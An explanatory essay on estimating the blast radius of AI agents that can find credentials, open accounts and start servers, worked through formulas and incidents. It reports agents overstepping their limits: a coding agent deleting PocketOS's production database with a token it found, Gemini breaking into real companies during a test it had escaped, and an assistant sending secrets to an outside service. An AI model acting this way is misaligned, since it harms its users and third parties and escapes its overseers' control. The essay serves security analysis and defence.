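# Can the blast radius of an AI agent be estimated when the agent can acquire new access?

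## What does a blast-radius estimate calculate, and what does it take for granted?

The blast radius of a software component is the set of systems, data and people that a single failure or misuse of that component can affect. Reliability teams estimate it before they change or test a running service. Security teams estimate it to judge how much damage a stolen password or a hijacked program could do. Both map which components can act on which others, then follow the connections outward from the component in question.

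Blast-radius estimation developed around software whose connections programmers had written in advance. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, is a harder case because it can gain connections while it works. It may find a working key, open an account, start a server or ask a person to do something. How far anyone can trust the estimate then depends on what it calculates and what it assumes.

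### From chaos experiments to permissions

In reliability work, the term is used in chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system to learn how the rest behaves. An engineer crashes a server or cuts a network connection and watches whether customers notice. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a statement of the method last revised in March 2019, recommends running such experiments on real customer traffic, because systems behave differently elsewhere. It also makes the engineer responsible for keeping the fallout small, a duty it calls "Minimize Blast Radius." The engineer chooses the radius before the experiment. *How to train your engineers in Chaos Engineering*, published by Gremlin, which sells chaos engineering tools, says the radius can be measured by the share of customers affected or by the number of infrastructure components.

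Other engineers build the limit into the service. They divide it into cells, which are complete, independent copies that each serve some of the customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares them to the watertight compartments of a ship. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* gives an example with ten cells that each hold 10% of the customers, so a fault that stays inside one cell can affect at most 10% of them. If the cells are separate, engineers can know this limit without tracing any calls. Proposals to cap the access an agent may hold apply the same idea.

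Security teams start from permissions instead of crashes. They estimate what somebody in control of a given account could read, change or delete. A permission allows a specific operation on a resource, and a credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, retells a practitioner's report from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials opened both stores. This is one person's account of one incident, but any company can easily check whether its own database and backups share credentials. The shared access is visible on a map of credentials, where both stores are one step from the agent, but not on an architecture diagram that shows them as separate boxes.

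### The calculation

Such a map is a graph of components and the edges between them. An edge is a connection through which one component can act on another, such as a call, a permission, a credential or a person's help. The recorded graph is the version a team has when it makes its estimate. Reach is everything the edges lead to from a starting component, directly or through other components.

Teams often collect the edges from traces, which record how individual requests travelled through a system. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) gives a typical rule, which adds an edge from service *i* to service *j* whenever *i* calls *j* or sends a message that *j* later consumes.

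When a service stops working, the damage spreads backwards to the services that call it, but when an intruder takes it over, the damage spreads forwards to whatever it can call. The number of services affected can differ a great deal between the two cases. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mapped 64,751 microservices at Alibaba, using 14 days of data collected in 2022. Microservices are small programs that each do a narrow job and call one another over a network. One of them had 13,030 direct callers, all of which would lose something if it went down. The microservice with the most outgoing connections called 2,245 others, which would be exposed if an intruder took it over. For an agent that misuses its access, the relevant count is the forward one.

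Write R(s) for the reach of a starting component s, leaving out s itself, and w(v) for the harm weight of a component v, meaning how bad it would be to lose or expose it. The blast radius is then a sum:

B(s) = Σ w(v), over every v in R(s)

Suppose a company has 40 systems of equal weight and a coding agent that can use three of them directly: the code repository, the issue tracker and the build server. The build server can publish to a package registry and write to a test database. A search outward from the agent finds the first three systems in one step, the other two in the next, and nothing new in the third, so it ends. The recorded blast radius is 5 of 40 systems, or 12.5%.

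The weights can matter as much as the number of systems. Suppose the test database holds copies of customer records and the company gives it a weight of 10 instead of 1. The same five systems now make up 14 of a total weight of 49, or about 29%, although no edge has changed.

A second version of the formula allows for failures that do not always spread. It puts a probability on each edge and adds up expected harm:

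E[B(s)] = Σ w(v) · P(s → v), over every v other than s

P(s → v) is the probability that trouble starting at s reaches v. If only one path leads from s to v and the edges are independent, it is the product of the edge probabilities along that path. With equal weights again, and every edge in the example passing trouble on half the time, the three direct systems contribute 0.5 each and the two behind the build server 0.25 each, for an expected radius of 2 systems. If the code repository could also publish to the package registry, two separate routes would lead to the registry, and its probability would rise from 0.25 to 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. This last formula doesn't work when routes share edges. A team can then estimate the radius by simulation, switching each edge on or off at random according to its probability, adding up the weights of the systems still reachable from s, and averaging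 over many rounds.

The weak point of this version is its assumption that the edges are independent. If they are, the chance that trouble reaches all five systems is 1 in 32. But an agent working from one mistaken idea may well use all its connections for the same reason. If the edges switch on and off together, the chance that trouble reaches all five is 1 in 2, sixteen times as high, though the expected radius rises only from 2 to 2.5.

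Some authors deliberately leave out likelihood. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) score the risk of a proposed action by the largest of three quantities: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects cascade. They call the last of these "blast radius", and treat all three as measures of impact alone so that the result can serve as a safety limit. This seems the sounder starting point for agents. A company has years of records on how often its build server fails, but usually nothing comparable on how often a new agent will misuse it, so any probability assigned to that misuse would be a guess.

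### Three assumptions behind the figure

The answer "5 of 40" is correct if three conditions hold. First, the map is complete, meaning the recorded graph includes every working edge. Second, the map is stable, meaning no edge appears or disappears during the period the estimate covers. Third, the starting component is passive, meaning that when it goes wrong, the problem spreads along the edges it already has, and it does not search for others.

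An edge that is recorded in the map but no longer works can make the estimate too high. Missing edges are more dangerous because they can lead a team to underestimate the blast radius. They can never make the estimate too high, since adding an edge never reduces what the agent can reach.

### How good were the maps of ordinary software?

Doubts about whether dependency maps are complete predate AI agents. *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* (Luo and Xu, 2021), a much-used description of a large system, found that Alibaba's call graphs were shaped roughly like trees, varied greatly in size and had many heavily used hot spots. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) later examined the company's public trace data and found that inconsistencies in the 2021 set prevent anyone from accurately reconstructing the full call structure. The 2022 set had the same inconsistencies at a much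 lower rate. Casper, an algorithm from their group, the DOCC Lab at Tufts University, partly fixes the problem by using redundancy in the records to rebuild structures that researchers would otherwise discard or distort. Some of the inconsistencies may come from how Alibaba prepared the data for release, so its own engineers may see more than outsiders do.

Traces can be incomplete even when researchers have access to a company's internal records. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta’s microservice architecture*, analysed 6.5 million traces from a single day at Meta and found many call paths that broke off early. The causes were limits on how much the tracing system may record, lost records, and services with no tracing. Most of the missing parts could not be recovered. Among requests that rank items such as posts in a feed, 80% of the paths that reached the third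 level ended at a service that could only be inferred from the trace. Most ranking requests never go that deep, so the typical trace was fine, and Meta's map of which services communicate with each other comes from separate logs. The gaps are in the deep branches, where a person drawing the map from memory would also be least sure.

Rare paths are even harder to capture in traces. At Alibaba, 21% of microservices received fewer than ten calls in two weeks. Meta sampled one request type at a rate of 0.01%. As an illustration, combining these figures gives a microservice with ten calls at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in the traces. Rare paths can also differ substantially from common ones. Winchester and colleagues studied customer-facing functions that nearly always produce the same call graph. Of the exceptional graphs, 35% shared less than half their calls with the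 usual one, and 15% shared none.

Automatic discovery may not find every dependency. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that recovered a graph of 32 edges among 20 services from three minutes of observation, without reading any configuration. However, its developers had written the test system and sent traffic through it at an even rate. They state that they have no evidence about coverage where traffic is skewed and some code runs only under special conditions. Documents can also be incomplete, because they record what the designers intended and may miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs, as *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* points out. Missing fallbacks is a problem for a blast-radius estimate because they run when something else has failed, which is the situation the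 estimate is meant to cover.

Some edges exist because programs share a machine. The machines in the Alibaba data hosted 15 microservice instances each on average, and a program that uses up a machine's memory or processor time can slow the others on it without calling them, so a trace of calls would not contain that edge.

O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book on chaos engineering, reports that some experiments meant for a small percentage of users affected more of them through cascading failures, and the engineers had to make an emergency stop. Because the engineers had chosen the radius in advance and were watching closely, these experiments tested the estimate directly, and it was too low.

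Services look more stable than Meta's overall turnover would imply. Over 22 months, Meta deployed 180,000 new service names and retired 89.7% of them, but most of that turnover came from a platform that gives each machine-learning model it hosts a separate service name. Among regular services, Huye and colleagues found that 7.7% disappeared within a week and 40% were present throughout. Alibaba created 64 microservices and retired 157 in two weeks, out of about 28,000 for which the researchers had the relevant data, so under 1% came or went.

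The connections in use change faster than the components do. One microservice at Alibaba ranked 26th by number of callers over two weeks but only 4,809th when callers were counted minute by minute, because it seldom had many at once. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) reports that the average service at Alibaba has more than 45 different call graphs, in proportions that shift over time. A map built from two weeks of data will overstate what is active at any moment, but it is clearly the better choice for a safety estimate, because a map built from a few minutes will leave out much of what can happen.

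So the maps were wrong in ordinary software too, but a diligent team could improve them by observing for longer, adding tracing to the services that lacked it and redrawing the map after each release. Nearly every new edge appeared because a person had written or deployed something, which usually left a record.

### What changes when the component searches

The assumption that a failed component stays passive was so safe that hardly anyone had reason to write it down. A crashed build server does not search shared folders for a password to the billing system. Even software that reroutes around a failure uses a fallback that a programmer built in.

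Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from conventional distributed systems by where their control flow comes from. In a conventional system the code fixes the call graph, whereas an agent chooses its sequence of actions as it runs, based on text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has read. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which would receive a copy of the data. It can also hand the review to another agent, which has its own credentials. All of these routes serve the same goal, and the systems the task touches are not settled until the agent picks one.

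The coding agent at the company with 40 systems is in the same position. Suppose its task is to fix a failing test, and the test needs data that the test database does not hold. An ordinary script would stop with an error, but the agent may look for the data elsewhere because it still has a goal to meet. This can happen without malice or a malfunction, even if the recorded graph accurately describes what the agent could use when it started.

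Security teams have always dealt with intruders who search, and careful teams assume that an attacker will try every edge on the map and probably find a few that are not on it. But an intruder's search begins with a break-in, which is rare and which the team is trying to prevent, while an agent searches as part of the normal work the company is paying for.

The older problems also get worse when a program isn't passive. A forgotten key in a configuration file may be missing from the map for years without doing harm, as long as only passive programs run near it. But an agent that reads the file while looking for a way to continue its task can use the key. Whether that connection is a new edge or an old one that nobody had recorded is a separate question. Either way, the missing edges are now the ones that a search is good at finding, rather than a random sample of rarely used paths.

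An agent's permitted actions can also provoke responses that harm its user, and a list of permissions doesn't include those responses. Shi and colleagues describe the Doubao AI Phone, a handset with a built-in agent, which in December 2025 reportedly got many users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen. The users had asked the agent to grab tickets or flash-sale goods. It tapped the screen faster than any person could, and the services mistook the users for bots. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and a count of what it could access would have included both apps, but not the chance that the companies behind them would lock the owner out.

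### Two ways of drawing the boundary

Recent work on agents defines blast radius in two ways, which can give different numbers for the same company. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports the graph-theoretic definition, which is all the resource nodes a subject can access within a permission graph. Jarmak counts everything a single error or break-in could touch or bring about "before a new authorization decision is required".

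Suppose a release manager has to approve everything the build server publishes to the package registry. The permission graph still includes the build server's right to publish, so the count stays at 5. By Jarmak's definition, the radius ends at the release manager, so the count is 4. Now suppose there is no approval step, but a file in the code repository contains a working key to the production database. A graph of the permissions granted to the agent and the build server has no edge for that key, so the count is again 5. Jarmak counts what the agent can effectively do, including through credentials, network routes, delegated tokens and any service that will act on its behalf. That puts the production database inside the radius and makes the count at least 6. Instructing the agent to leave the database alone would not lower the count, because the agent could still reach it.

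Jarmak's version is closer to what goes wrong in practice, as the lost backups illustrate, but it depends heavily on the phrase "new authorization decision". When the agent presents the key, the production database checks it and lets the agent in. Taken literally, the phrase would cover that check, and every agent's blast radius would end at the first login screen. Jarmak's list of capabilities includes credentials, so the phrase must mean a point at which a person or a policy could refuse this particular action even though the key is valid. An account that the agent opens for itself is harder to classify, because the provider let the agent in through its sign-up page but nobody at the agent's own company made a decision.

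The permission graph is practical because a team can often compute it from records it already keeps. Jarmak's count needs an inventory of every credential source, network path, mounted file system and helper service, and of everything each of them can affect. Jarmak also advises retesting the boundaries after any change to a role, a delegation path or a tool. That works when the company makes the changes, but an agent can make one itself in the middle of a run, days before the next test.

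## When an agent finds a credential, is that a new connection or a gap in the map?

A credential that an agent finds usually reveals a gap in the map. If the credential works when the agent finds it, it was almost certainly working before the agent started, and anyone else who came across it could have used it too. This connection is a latent edge, which already works but is missing from the recorded graph. A created edge does not exist until the agent acts, for example by signing up for an account with an outside service.

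An edge is latent if the same connection would have worked for somebody else a minute before the run began. Otherwise it is new. The difference matters because a team can find latent edges before the run, using a good inventory of keys and passwords and what each one opens, and then close them or add them to the map, but no inventory can list an account that nobody has opened yet.

In May 2026 Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described an unusually clear example of a latent edge. An administrator at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had left files of passwords and keys in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One file, titled "importantAWStokens", held administrative credentials for three servers in Amazon's cloud for government customers. Any program that read the file could have acted on those servers, and it is very unlikely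 that a map of the agency's systems showed this connection.

A single set of tests can produce both kinds of edge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers runs in which the company's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. One model found a latent edge when it read credentials from a page that a company had left exposed. Another added two created edges by opening an email account and using it to register an account with a public software library.

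### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held live customer data, on 24 April 2026. The details match the deletion that Jarmak retells. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion on social media, and Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later.

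Crane never published a map, but his statements imply one. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the service where developers try out changes. Somewhere in the company's files there was also a token for adding and removing custom domains, the web addresses under which a service appears. On that map, the two have nothing to do with each other, and neither leads to the production database:

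agent → staging environment

token → domain settings

The working connections were different:

agent → unrelated file → token → Railway's whole programming interface → production volume → database and backups

According to Crane's account in the Financial Express, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. It looked for a token and found the one for domains in a file unrelated to its task. The token was valid for every command that other software can send to Railway through its programming interface (API), including the one that deletes volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared from view along with the database.

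Every connection in that chain existed before the agent started, so all the edges were latent. But Crane's map was wrong about them in different ways. The edge from the agent to the token was missing. Crane knew about the token and had a purpose for it, but he was mistaken about what it gave access to. He said he would never have stored it there if he had known it could delete production volumes.

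An inventory that labelled tokens by purpose could easily have repeated that mistake. It would have listed this token as "domains", and a reviewer would probably not have checked further. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project. This token had the broadest scope available, the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. To support a blast-radius estimate, an inventory has to record what the provider will let each key do, regardless of why its owner created it.

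The agent may also have had a faulty map. When Crane asked it to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused that action, but if this one is accurate, nobody involved knew which environments the deletion would affect.

Reports of the recovery differ. Information Age reported that Crane at first said the newest usable backup was three months old and all bookings made since then were gone. Techzine wrote that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. But Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that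 both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch, after about 30 hours of disruption. Techzine's version probably reflects the situation before Railway stepped in. Crane, who had good reason to complain if records were still missing, confirmed that the data was back.

Railway could restore the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case a data centre fails. Crane seems not to have known about those either. So after underestimating what the agent could reach, he believed for a day or so that he had permanently lost more than he had. In the blast-radius formula, the production database belonged inside the agent's reach, but its harm weight turned out to be about 30 hours of disruption instead of three months of lost records.

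### Keys to other companies' systems

PocketOS could at least have searched its own files for credentials. But when Irregular, an Israeli company, tested Google's Gemini model in May 2026, the working credentials belonged to third parties.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a test run by Irregular, a firm that AI developers hire to find out how well their models can hack. Gemini had to obtain information from a fictional company inside a simulated network. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini had internet access, which Irregular had not intended. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's system. In two others, it searched the web for the fictional company's name, found public repositories containing other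 companies' credentials, and used the credentials to get into those companies' systems.

Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognized that the systems were real. Gemini had mistaken the sites for part of the test, according to a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular told Google about the entries in late July, but Google made them public only in September, after the Journal asked about them. Google said it hadn't disclosed them earlier because they had done the companies no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

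Google counts two instances in which a model used credentials that somebody had posted publicly, while Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mentions only one. It also reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That figure is hard to use because Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been in total. Security experts criticised this omission in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Google's count is more specific, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's break-ins.

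The credentials in the repositories were latent edges, since they would have worked for anyone who had tried them the day before. The guessed password was also a latent edge, although a search for stored keys would not have found it. To find it, the company would have needed to test its accounts for weak passwords.

But no single team could have made the whole inventory before the run, although somebody could have found each edge. The companies that had leaked their credentials could have found them, but they had no reason to put a Google test model on their maps. Irregular knew about the model but could hardly have listed every working password in every public repository. It could, however, have found a latent edge on its own side, the open internet connection. Closing that connection would have put all the other edges out of reach without anyone having to list them.

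Even that edge can be hard to find. Irregular also tested models for Anthropic, and in July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 past runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It reported three incidents. In August, Anthropic found that the search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. A team estimating blast radius before a run has less information than Anthropic had when it searched its own records of past runs for one kind of edge.

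### How many working keys are there to find?

Most published figures on leaked credentials come from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding them. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets (keys, tokens or passwords left in readable text) in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. News reports usually lead with this number, but it is a poor measure of an agent's reach because it counts leaks, and many of the leaked keys no longer work.

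How long leaked keys keep working matters more for an estimate. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked. A year earlier, the share was nearly 70%, so roughly nine in ten of the keys that still worked in January 2025 lasted another year. GitGuardian attributes this to teams copying a key into build systems, software images and other repositories. Replacing the key then risks breaking something, so many teams do nothing.

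An agent inside a company also works among private files, which people handle less carefully than public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded in 2025, 28% occurred entirely outside code, in chat, ticket and documentation tools where people paste keys while fixing something in a hurry. The coding agent at the company with 40 systems can directly use both a code repository and an issue tracker.

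The closest thing to a census of the machines themselves comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which tampered software packages collected credentials from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were automated build machines. It found 33,185 different credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked. That is about 11%, or roughly one working credential for every two machines. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a program reading files there for some other reason would have several chances to come across it.

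The keys were unevenly spread across the machines. GitGuardian's published breakdown lists 3,074 of them (44%) as holding more than ten secrets each, but the figure in the text of its full report is about 30%. The machines aren't a random sample, since all of them had installed a tampered package. Owners who heard of the attack had some time to cancel their keys before GitGuardian tested them, so more keys probably worked on the day of the attack than in the tests.

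Agents introduce some new places where credentials can be found. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools, and its configuration files often contain the credentials for those tools. In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, but it also reports that about 10% of working secrets can do little damage because they open test systems or trivial data. The risk of undercounting looks larger, because a team that deals only with confirmed keys will miss the secrets that have no automatic check for whether they still work, which are about 46% of those GitGuardian rates as critical.

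The checks that exist are simple. GitHub's *About validity checks* describes a feature that sends a detected credential to the service that issued it to see whether the service still accepts it. GitHub built a check of this kind for its own repositories when it cleared its backlog of exposed secrets, which is good evidence that a determined organisation can find latent edges before anyone uses them. Such a check would not have been enough for PocketOS, because it would have shown only that the token for domains was valid, and somebody would still have had to look up what the token gave access to.

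The access a key grants can also change after the inventory is made. *Exposed Google API Keys Enable Unauthorized Access to Gemini AI and Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes old Google cloud keys that developers had considered safe to publish in their code. Researchers discovered that the same keys now gave access to Gemini, which let anyone who had them reach private data and run up charges on the owner's account. The problem affected thousands of organisations, including Google itself. An inventory that marked those keys as harmless would have been correct at first and wrong later, even though the company had changed nothing.

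### Is this just an old access problem?

Many security professionals see nothing new here. A commentary in SC Media, a trade publication, argues that the Gemini entries were "never really an AI story". In two of the three cases, somebody had left a working credential in public and never cancelled it, and any person or script could have used it. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. He had already taken this view when an OpenAI test agent got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this view, the method of estimating blast radius is sound, but the map was missing some connections, and the remedy is to find them and cancel the exposed credentials.

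Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion is good evidence for this side. Railway changed its API so that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours, as was already true of volumes deleted through its website. The change required no theory of how agents behave, and it would protect a customer equally well against a careless employee or a faulty script.

Critics also told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss in part to a decision to give an agent access to production code, and Railway's chief executive spoke of an agent "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane is right that nobody decided to let this agent delete the database, so a list of the permissions granted to it would leave that ability out. But his critics are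 also right, because the agent could read a file containing a key that allowed the deletion, and a count of what it could effectively do would include it.

The objection doesn't adequately explain why such keys stayed off the map for so long. Leaving them off was reasonable for most of the software near them. Suppose the company with 40 systems has a forgotten token in its code repository. The token gives access to the company's hosting platform, which controls 22 systems that the coding agent could not otherwise reach. The recorded graph correctly shows the platform and its 22 connections, and lacks only the edge from the repository to the platform.

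If an ordinary test script did the agent's job with access to the same three systems, it could not act on the hosting platform, because no line of the script would open the file containing the token. The script could reach 5 systems with or without the token there, so the map is complete for the script.

With the agent back in place, it may come across the token while looking for the missing test data and try it. Its reach therefore includes the original 5 systems, the platform, and the 22 systems behind the platform. That is 28 of 40 systems, or 70%, compared with the recorded estimate of 12.5%. The files and the token have not changed, but one more edge now counts because the agent next to it searches.

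An intruder who took over the script could have used the token too, but break-ins are rare. If, to use invented numbers, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an intruder gets in and uses the token, it adds 23 × 0.001, or about 0.02 systems, to the year's expected blast radius. A busy team could reasonably leave that until later. But if the agent uses the token in 1 task out of 100 and carries out 200 independent tasks a year, the chance that it uses the token at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The token then adds 23 × 0.87, or about 20 systems.

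The SC Media commentary partly concedes this. It observes that machines are now actively looking for a leaked credential that might once have gone unnoticed for four years, and it rightly takes this as a reason to clean up faster. It is also a reason to stop describing the map as merely incomplete, because the same map was good enough for the script.

The objectors are right about the cause and the fix. In the PocketOS case and in the two Gemini runs that used leaked credentials, the edges were latent, and cancelling the keys would have removed them. At the company with 40 systems, cancelling one token brings the agent's reach back down from 28 systems to 5. Replacing the token with one that can change only domain settings reduces the reach to 6, because the agent can still act on part of the platform. Either fix takes minutes once somebody knows that the token exists and what it gives access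 to.

They are less convincing when they treat the inventory as a chore that any competent team could finish. Some keys belong to other companies, some can't be tested to see whether they work, and some give access to more this year than last. A team with limited time would do best to start with whatever the agent can read, including old tickets and configuration files, even if nothing there has ever caused trouble.

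## What happens when an agent can open accounts, start servers or hire people?

Cancelling old keys does not remove created edges, and some providers now offer products that let agents create them. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and software, announced on 30 April that agents could open Cloudflare accounts for their users, buy web addresses and put software online. It designed the protocol for this with Stripe, a payments company, for the launch of Stripe Projects, a tool for setting up online services by typing commands.

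### Opening an account

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to build a website and publish it at a new address. The developer has signed in to Stripe but has never used Cloudflare. The protocol then works like this:

1. The agent asks Stripe Projects for its catalogue of services and picks the ones it needs. The developer doesn't have to know that these services exist.
2. Stripe confirms the developer's identity to Cloudflare. Cloudflare opens an account in the developer's name and returns an API token, which Stripe Projects stores where the agent can use it.
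3. When the agent orders something that costs money, such as the web address, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token to charge. The agent never sees the card number.
4. The agent uses the API token to publish the site.

Before the run, the map had one relevant line:

agent → Stripe Projects → catalogue of providers

Afterwards it has a second, made of created edges:

agent → API token → new Cloudflare account → public website

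The API token is a bearer token, which means any person or program with a copy of it has the same access to the account.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still require a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting the terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the code. Most of this can happen before the agent starts. For users who want no browser pop-ups, Stripe recommends signing in, linking the providers and adding a payment method beforehand. The tool also has settings that accept providers' terms and other confirmations without asking. A developer who does all this has approved a way for the agent to acquire new access before the agent has chosen what to acquire.

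The timing of approval affects the estimate, because Jarmak's definition ends the blast radius at the next authorization decision. If the developer has approved everything in advance, every service in the catalogue lies inside the radius. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that build the same ability into their own products, sets a stricter rule. It tells them to get fresh approval before they create, link, change or remove a resource, and to ask again if the price or terms have since changed. Under that rule, the radius ends at the person who approves each request, if they read it.

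A new account is empty, so at first it gives the agent no access to anything the company already has. Linking an existing account can give the agent more access. If the developer's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare customer, Cloudflare shows a permission screen instead of opening an account. The existing account may hold the company's live websites, and how much of it the agent can affect depends on the permissions granted on that screen.

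### What the spending cap limits

By default, Stripe caps an agent's spending at $100 a month per provider. The catalogue lists more than 60 providers, so an agent that used them all could spend more than $6,000 a month without exceeding any cap. Users can lower the caps, and a later update lets them set a different cap for each provider (Banna, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*).

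The cap limits the loss from some mistakes. InfoQ repeats a developer's scenario in which an agent keeps retrying a faulty call overnight and runs up $400 on a $5 task. The default cap would limit the loss at a single provider to $100. But the cap does little to prevent cheap purchases of the wrong thing. According to a commenter InfoQ quotes, the user in Cloudflare's demonstration video asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc.

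The cap does not limit reach either, because many connections cost little or nothing. One of Stripe's sample requests to an agent is for a service "on the free tier". Suppose the company with 40 systems has 5,000 customers, and its test database holds copies of their records. The coding agent can read their email addresses through the build server but cannot write to anyone outside the company. If it then opens a free account with an email service from the catalogue, it can write to all 5,000 customers without spending anything. Each customer adds a term to the sum for B(s), weighted by the harm an unwanted message could do, regardless of the account's price.

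The danger here comes from combining two connections. The agent could already read the customer records, but this did limited harm while it had nowhere to send them. An email account would be harmless to these customers if the agent didn't have their addresses. Zhu and Wang (2026) generalize the problem in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. A company may want to let an agent read sensitive data or publish to outsiders, but never both, and checking each permission separately would miss the combination. In another of their examples, a task allows for one helper program, but the agent signs up four under different names. All four are free, so no spending limit would prevent this.

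### Servers with more authority than the agent that started them

InfoQ reported in May 2026 that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud still required a person to open an account. But an agent already working inside a company's cloud account can start a server there if it has the right permission.

A server often has to read files or call other services, so the customer can attach a role, a named set of permissions, to it. Programs running on the server can then use those permissions, including any program the agent puts there. This can greatly increase the agent's authority, meaning all the effects it can bring about, directly or through others, even though its own permissions stay the same.

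Zhu and Wang point out that the same authorized request can produce either a server that can read only the files for its task or one whose identity has much broader permissions. In their example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, order and delivery are all valid, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which the transaction record does not show.

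AWS and Google Cloud deal with part of this by requiring a second permission. To start a server with a particular role on AWS, an agent needs permission both to start the server and to pass it that role. Google Cloud requires permission to act as an identity before anyone can attach that identity to a resource. Without the second check, anyone who could start a server could gain the access of the most powerful role in the account by attaching that role to the server.

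The second permission also lets a team work out an upper limit before the run. Let r₁ to rₖ be the roles that the agent may attach, and let N be the servers it starts. If all the new authority comes through those roles, the agent's new reach lies within

R(s) ∪ N ∪ R(r₁) ∪ … ∪ R(rₖ)

Some roles may themselves let a program start servers and attach more roles. The team adds those roles and repeats the step until it finds no new ones.

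Suppose the company with 40 systems lets its coding agent start servers for running tests. A "test" role gives access only to the test database, which is already among the agent's 5 systems. A "deployment" role allows changes to 12 systems that the agent could not otherwise affect. If the agent starts one server and may attach only the test role, its reach is 6 of 41 systems, counting the new server, or about 15%. If it may attach any role, the limit is 18 of 41, or about 44%. The company could have calculated either figure before the server existed, from permissions it had already written down.

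This works less well with services whose settings someone else chooses. Zhu and Wang note that a provider can deliver exactly the service a customer ordered but give it a default identity or network access broader than the task needs. Cloud providers also have different rules for attaching roles, so a team that uses several providers has to repeat the work for each.

### What stays behind after the task

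The accounts and servers an agent acquires may remain after it finishes its task. A provider account linked through Stripe Projects stays authorized until the user removes the link. When a user removes a service, Stripe's tool shuts down the resource but leaves any credentials it has already written to the project's files. Stripe also warns platforms that unlinking a provider does not delete what runs there or guarantee that the provider cancels its tokens. Reaching the spending limit may not delete anything either. Zhu and Wang observe that a refund can also leave the access in place, because it returns the money without destroying the credential.

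An edge that an agent creates in one run is therefore a latent edge in the next. If an agent opens an account on Monday and leaves it open, the account works on Tuesday before that day's agent has done anything, and a graph recorded the previous week will not include it.

The next agent is also likely to come across the credential. Stripe Projects writes credentials as plain text into a settings file on the developer's machine, and coding agents often read such files. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from NordLayer, a security company, in which a coding assistant followed a project's instructions to get one access token from such a file. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, which included production passwords and a token for the personnel system, and sent the contents to an outside AI service.

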